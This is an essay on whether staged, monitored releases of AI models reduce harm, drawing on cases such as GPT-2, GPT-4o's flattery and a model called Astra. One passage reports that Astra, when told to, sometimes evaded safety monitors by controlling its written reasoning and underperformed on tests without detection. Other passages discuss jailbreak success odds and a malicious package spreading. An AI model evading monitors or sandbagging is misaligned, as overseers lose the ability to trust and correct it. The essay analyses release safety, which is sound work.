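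Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He had worked on the GPT-2 release and considered it an example of iterative deployment, because OpenAI published the model in steps and shared what it learned. The record supports him. His larger concern was that the company's new position favoured release unless someone could show overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. The chance to learn from use is a reason to release a model in small steps, but developers must still decide how much evidence each step requires.

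OpenAI's 2026 account of the long-horizon model contains the clearest version of its argument. No fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers must also learn from limited, monitored use and be able to pause it. For this to reduce harm overall, several other things must be true as well:

1. Early users resemble later ones, so the faults that matter appear early.
2. Someone notices the faults and reports them.
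3. The early stage causes little harm.
4. The developer can reverse the release.

The long-horizon incidents make it hard to dispute the first premise, that tests miss things. The other premises hold for only some faults.

### Whether early users resemble later ones

Releasing a model to a random sample of users works well for finding faults that appear in ordinary use, but badly for detecting misuse, because the people who would cause the most harm may be very few. Suppose that ten people out of 500 million would use a new model for a serious attack. If the developer gives it to a random 1% of users, there is about a 90% chance that none of the ten is among them. The developer would then see no attacks and release the model to everyone, including those ten people.

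People who want to misuse a model also adapt to staged releases. One person could open 100 accounts and have a 63% chance of getting at least one into the 1% group. Someone who finds a way around the safeguards during a small test has good reason to keep it secret until the full release. Vetted programmes such as Glasswing exclude these people as far as possible, which helps protect the public but prevents the developer from observing them.

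Drunk drivers and running children are hazards for a robotaxi, but road users rarely study its software for weeks to find a weakness. A million miles of driving therefore provides a fair sample of the drivers it will meet over the next million on the same streets. Testing an AI model with security professionals doesn't provide a fair sample of criminals, even after a million messages.

Developers instead hire people to attack the model. In one set of OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests that used jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this improvement, if an attacker could try ten different tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance that at least one worked. Astra has safeguards beyond its own refusals, and OpenAI may restrict an account after failed attempts, but a determined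 attacker, unlike an ordinary early user, can keep trying.

Driving software is only used for driving, but even well-meaning users keep finding new uses for a language model, and some of those uses will depend on tools that don't exist when the model is released. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) acknowledges that staged release may not reveal every use. It proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, to cover a wider range of uses. The board could also protect auditors who fear that the developer will cut off their access if they publish unflattering results. Such a board would help cover neglected languages and professions, but it could not find uses that nobody has thought of.

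### Whether anyone notices and reports the fault

Drivers notice many car faults immediately, as they did with the false braking in Tesla's beta, but a user may not recognise a model's fault. Someone GPT-4o encouraged to make an impulsive decision might have been delighted with the advice. Other users recognised the flattery, which was so common that complaints soon spread. If a model gave the same bad encouragement to only one user in 100,000, perhaps during a crisis, the pattern could go unnoticed for much longer. People who misuse a model don't report it for helping them.

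The developer of a hosted model can look for faults without waiting for complaints. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever outside customers use it with tools, and can automatically stop suspicious activity. This gives OpenAI far more information about Astra than it had about GPT-2, but the monitors rely partly on the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) found that Astra could control that reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI has mostly seen this behavior when the model was told to do it, and Astra behaved better overall than its predecessor. Less informative reasoning would still weaken both this kind of monitoring and replay tests.

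Reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. The user in India clearly described Bing's fault on Microsoft's website, but Microsoft still launched a chatbot with similar behaviour. A simple remedy would be to require the person approving a wider release to read the complaints from the previous stage and explain in writing what the company did about each kind of complaint.

### Whether the early harm is small

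The harm from an ordinary fault is roughly proportional to the number of users. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000 each week, a release to 5 million people harms up to 50 a week, and a release to 500 million harms up to 5,000. Staging helps with such faults for the same reason it helps with common faults in cars.

Harm from cyberattacks doesn't scale with the number of users, because one person with access to a model can harm people who have never used it. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on the software of most Glasswing partners could affect more than 100 million people, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. One robotaxi can hit only so many people, so the expected harm falls by half when a company halves the number of cars. Cutting the approved customers for a cyber model by the same proportion may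 do little if the dangerous one remains.

Every copy of a model also has the same faults. Cars running the same software share faults too, as when seven Waymos drove into the same construction zone, but each car has to reach the construction zone before it can make the mistake. A jailbreak that works on one copy of a model usually works on all of them, and whoever finds it can post it online for thousands of people to use that evening. The first harmful use might be the only warning before many others.

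Limiting access to a small group is a reasonable safeguard against a model's everyday mistakes, but it isn't enough for a model with dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to accept this, since they restrict both who can use the model and what most users can do with it.

### Whether a release can be reversed

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within days because the model ran on OpenAI's computers. Hosted models are easier to correct than even cars, which may be on the road or out of range when the developer sends a correction. But withdrawing a model doesn't undo what happened while it was available, and an agent can do harm well before a withdrawal that takes days. Mythos 5's malicious package reached 15 real systems in about an hour.

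A developer cannot recall published model weights once thousands of people have copied them. If OpenAI had discovered serious misuse of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, it could have held back the largest version, but the 774-million-parameter version would have stayed in circulation.

A developer can host a model first and publish the weights later, so that it has time to correct mistakes before the weights are public. Stability AI tried this with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release began. It also notes that substantial research into a model's effects on society generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A staged release therefore needs strong protection for the weights from the first day, because a leak ends the limited test and makes the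 model permanently available to everyone.
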